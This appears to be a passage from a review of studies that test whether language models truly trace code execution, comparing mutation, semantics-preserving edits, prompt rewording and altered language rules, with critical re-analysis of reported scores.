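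The tests from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each caught 86.1% of the mutants. The paper reports 94.4% (102 mutants) for Gemini 2.5 Pro and calls this lead statistically significant. But Gemini's results for the 11 programs add up to only 92 mutants (85.2%), which would put it slightly behind the other two. Its results by kind of edit do add up to 102, so the two breakdowns conflict and the lead may not exist.

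The counting method could also raise all three scores. A mutant counted as caught if its output differed from the expected output the model had written for the test. If that expected output was wrong, even the original program would fail the test, and a mutant could count as caught by accident. Kabir and colleagues also ran the tests on the original programs, but they don't say whether they removed the tests that those programs failed.

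One 211-line program was much harder than the rest. It steps through a sequence of signals over time, so an edit may have no visible effect until the controller has run the code several times. Gemini's and Claude's tests each caught one of its ten mutants, and GPT-5.2's caught five. To catch the others, a model would have had to choose inputs over many cycles and work out the correct output at the end, which requires predicting a long execution.

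### Edits that should leave the answer unchanged

A behaviour-preserving edit tests for the opposite fault. It doesn't change the correct output, so a model that follows the program should give the same answer before and after the edit.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, made five kinds of behaviour-preserving edits to programs from LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval and asked nine models to predict the outputs. Their example is a function that adds up the even numbers in a list. One edit renames `sum` to `uoWIfiQc`, and another turns `n % 2 == 0` into `0 == n % 2`. The others swap the two branches of an `if` and negate its condition, rewrite a `for` loop as a `while` loop, or move a loop's last iteration to after the loop. Every version returns 6 for [1, 2, 3, 4].

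The table gives the percentage of correct outputs on LiveCodeBench for four of the models.

| Model | Original | Renamed variable | Mirrored comparison | `for` to `while` | Last pass moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 62.4 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.6 | 76.6 | 58.5 | 49.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 81.0 | 72.4 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 76.0 | 55.3 | 29.6 |

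Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models are fragile, with drops of up to 70 points. That conclusion is risky to repeat uncritically, because the last column shows that all nine models, strong and weak, kept between 24% and 33% of their original score.

If the models differed in how well they cope with the edit, those shares should differ too. A likelier explanation is that the scores cover every program in the benchmark, including programs that have no loop of the right kind. Then

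reported score = share of programs that the edit fits × accuracy on the edited programs.

If the edit can be applied to only 30% of the programs, a model that gets all of those right scores 30%, almost exactly Gemini 3's score. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska describe their figures as percentages of the distinct programs in each benchmark, which is consistent with this explanation. The smaller drops for the other structural edits may have the same cause.

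Another feature of the counting may explain why renaming helped most models. Each program had up to two edited versions, so if one correct answer was enough, a model had up to two chances on the edited programs. Something other than the edits was probably lowering Gemini 3's scores, since it scored 76.8% on the unedited CRUXEval programs, where Spiess and colleagues measured 99% for Gemini 3 Pro.

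In the study's other, more informative experiment, experts read the models' explanations on LiveCodeBench and checked whether each correct answer followed from a correct account of how the program ran. For Llama 3.2, a small general model, 55.1% of the correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. The share was 50.0% for Mistral 7B, 10.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 0.2% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. A correct output is therefore weak evidence that some small models traced the program, but much better evidence that the strongest ones did, at least when they explain their answers.

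One of the paper's examples shows that a variable's name can affect whether a model answers correctly. A function starts with a set containing only 1 and adds numbers while the set has fewer than `n` elements. When `n` is 1, the loop never runs and the function returns 1. Qwen2.5-Coder answered 3, stating that the loop would run once, then corrected itself after being told it was wrong. SemCoder answered correctly the first time. Both models failed after the researchers renamed the set from `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`.

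### New inputs, rewritten code and a reworded prompt

Spiess and colleagues changed the code as well as the inputs of CRUXEval programs. They swapped operands and blocks, converted between `for` and `while` loops, and inserted code that never runs. In a separate test, they replaced names in the programs with common but unrelated ones from 50 Python projects. They also tried a longer prompt that told the model to track types and report any error the code would raise. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs.

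| What changed | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Inputs | 96.6 | 79.6 | 99.4 |
| Structure of the code | 87.9 | 76.4 | 95.8 |
| Names | 93.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |
| Prompt | 97.1 | 76.2 | 99.4 |
| Prompt and inputs | 96.9 | 76.0 | 99.3 |

The two rows for changed code use a slightly different set of programs, on which the unchanged scores were nearly the same.

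GPT-5.2's score fell from 99% to between 76% and 80% whatever was changed. Rewording the prompt lowered its score on the old inputs by 23 points, and with that prompt it did equally well on old and new inputs, so harder inputs alone don't explain the drop. The 99% therefore seems to have depended on the exact published combination of prompt, program and input, and the model's real ability under these conditions was probably nearer 76% to 80%.

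Memorised answers could explain this, but only if recall depended heavily on the prompt's wording, because the reworded prompt left the program and its input untouched. Alternatively, the unchanged run may have taken place under different conditions, for instance with another version of the model under the same name. The new prompt also led GPT-5.2 to wrongly predict an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right.

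Spiess and colleagues don't report GPT-5.2's reasoning effort. The model may have reasoned little at its default settings, especially since the original prompt forbids any extra output. This would help explain why GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, beat it by 17 points on new inputs. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed model and that compression made it less prone to overfitting, but they have no direct evidence for this. Running GPT-5.2 at several reasoning efforts would be a simple test of the first explanation.

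The scores of smaller open models changed much less. DeepSeek's 7B distilled reasoning model scored 62.6% on the original code, 60.3% on the restructured code and 61.5% on the code with new names. GPT-5.2 scored higher in every condition, so this stability doesn't mean that the smaller model understands programs better. A model will also look robust if its original score wasn't inflated.

Spiess and colleagues separately tested the new inputs that made the programs crash. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error for 14.8% of them, compared with 48.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 72.0% for GPT-5 Nano. After they added an instruction and an example about errors, the scores rose to 80.6%, 98.2% and 88.5%, respectively. The original prompt called for an output value, and the models apparently tried to supply one. A mutation test that kept crashing mutants would have the same problem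 unless its prompt mentioned errors.

### Changed rules of the language

A tester can also keep the program's text and change what its symbols mean. In PLSemanticsBench, Thimmaiah and colleagues made `+` mean subtraction. In a second version, they replaced the usual symbols with unfamiliar ones from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script but kept the meanings the same. In both versions, the prompt includes formal rules that define the symbols.

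The two kinds of program are out of distribution in different senses. Programs in the ancient script are very improbable text, but the symbols don't suggest a wrong answer. Programs with exchanged meanings look ordinary and are misleading. The table gives the percentage of short human-written programs for which models correctly predicted the final values of all variables.

| Model | Usual rules | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
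|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Misleading symbols hurt performance far more than unfamiliar ones for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. This agrees with evidence from counterfeits that ordinary-looking code can mislead a model without being improbable. Difficulty reading the definitions can't explain the result, because most of the models scored close to 100% when matching individual rules to English descriptions.

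Step-by-step reasoning didn't help when the meanings of symbols such as `+` were exchanged. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score under the usual rules from 24% to 65%, but its score with exchanged meanings went from 6% to 3%. A model that writes out its steps using the usual meaning of `+` will still reach the wrong answer.

Scores also depended on how the rules were written. The table uses small-step rules, which define each elementary computation separately. With a second, coarser notation, QwQ-32B's score on exchanged meanings rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. A single score therefore doesn't measure a fixed ability to set habits aside.

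Even the strongest models lost accuracy on long programs when the rules were altered. On the randomly generated long programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% under the usual rules, 39% with exchanged meanings and 47% with unfamiliar symbols. When models had to write out every rule and intermediate state for the short programs, only four of the 11 got any completely right, and the best score was 35%.

These tests require a model to replace a familiar rule with a new one. A mutant follows the ordinary rules of Python, so a model can read it correctly with the habits it already has. QwQ-32B and o3-mini got nearly all the mutated common functions right in Yang and colleagues' test. The two models' trouble with exchanged meanings shows that they didn't reliably adopt a new rule, not that they misread unfamiliar programs written in ordinary Python.

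### What each kind of change can reveal

| Change | Correct answer | What a failure suggests | What could still explain a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-preserving edit | stays the same | The model reacts to irrelevant differences | It recognised the program and ignored the details |
| Behaviour-changing edit | changes | The model ignores a relevant difference | It recognised the mutant as another common program |
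| New input | usually changes | The model recalled the old output, or the new input is harder | It knows what this kind of program usually does |
| Reworded prompt | stays the same | The model depends on familiar wording | It recalled the answer from the program and input |
| New language rule | usually changes | The model kept the old meaning | It can follow the rule only in short programs |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a model recognises `slice` and always returns what a slice should contain. With start 1 and end 3, it answers [20, 30] without tracing the code. Rewriting the loop, renaming `i` or changing the inputs won't make its answer wrong, but the behaviour-changing edit will.

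A model may also fail in the opposite way, detecting every changed operator but treating a renamed variable as a change in behaviour. GPT-4.1-nano came close to this in SCRBench, where it correctly identified nearly all the non-equivalent pairs but labelled most of the equivalent ones non-equivalent. A test with only behaviour-changing edits would have given it an almost perfect score.

Testers could combine the two kinds of edit by asking, in separate prompts, about each original program, a rewritten version with the same behaviour, and a mutant. For `slice`, the correct answers would be [30, 40, 50], [30, 40, 50] and [40, 50]. If a program counts only when all three answers are right, a model gets no credit for always giving the usual output or for changing its answer whenever the text changes.
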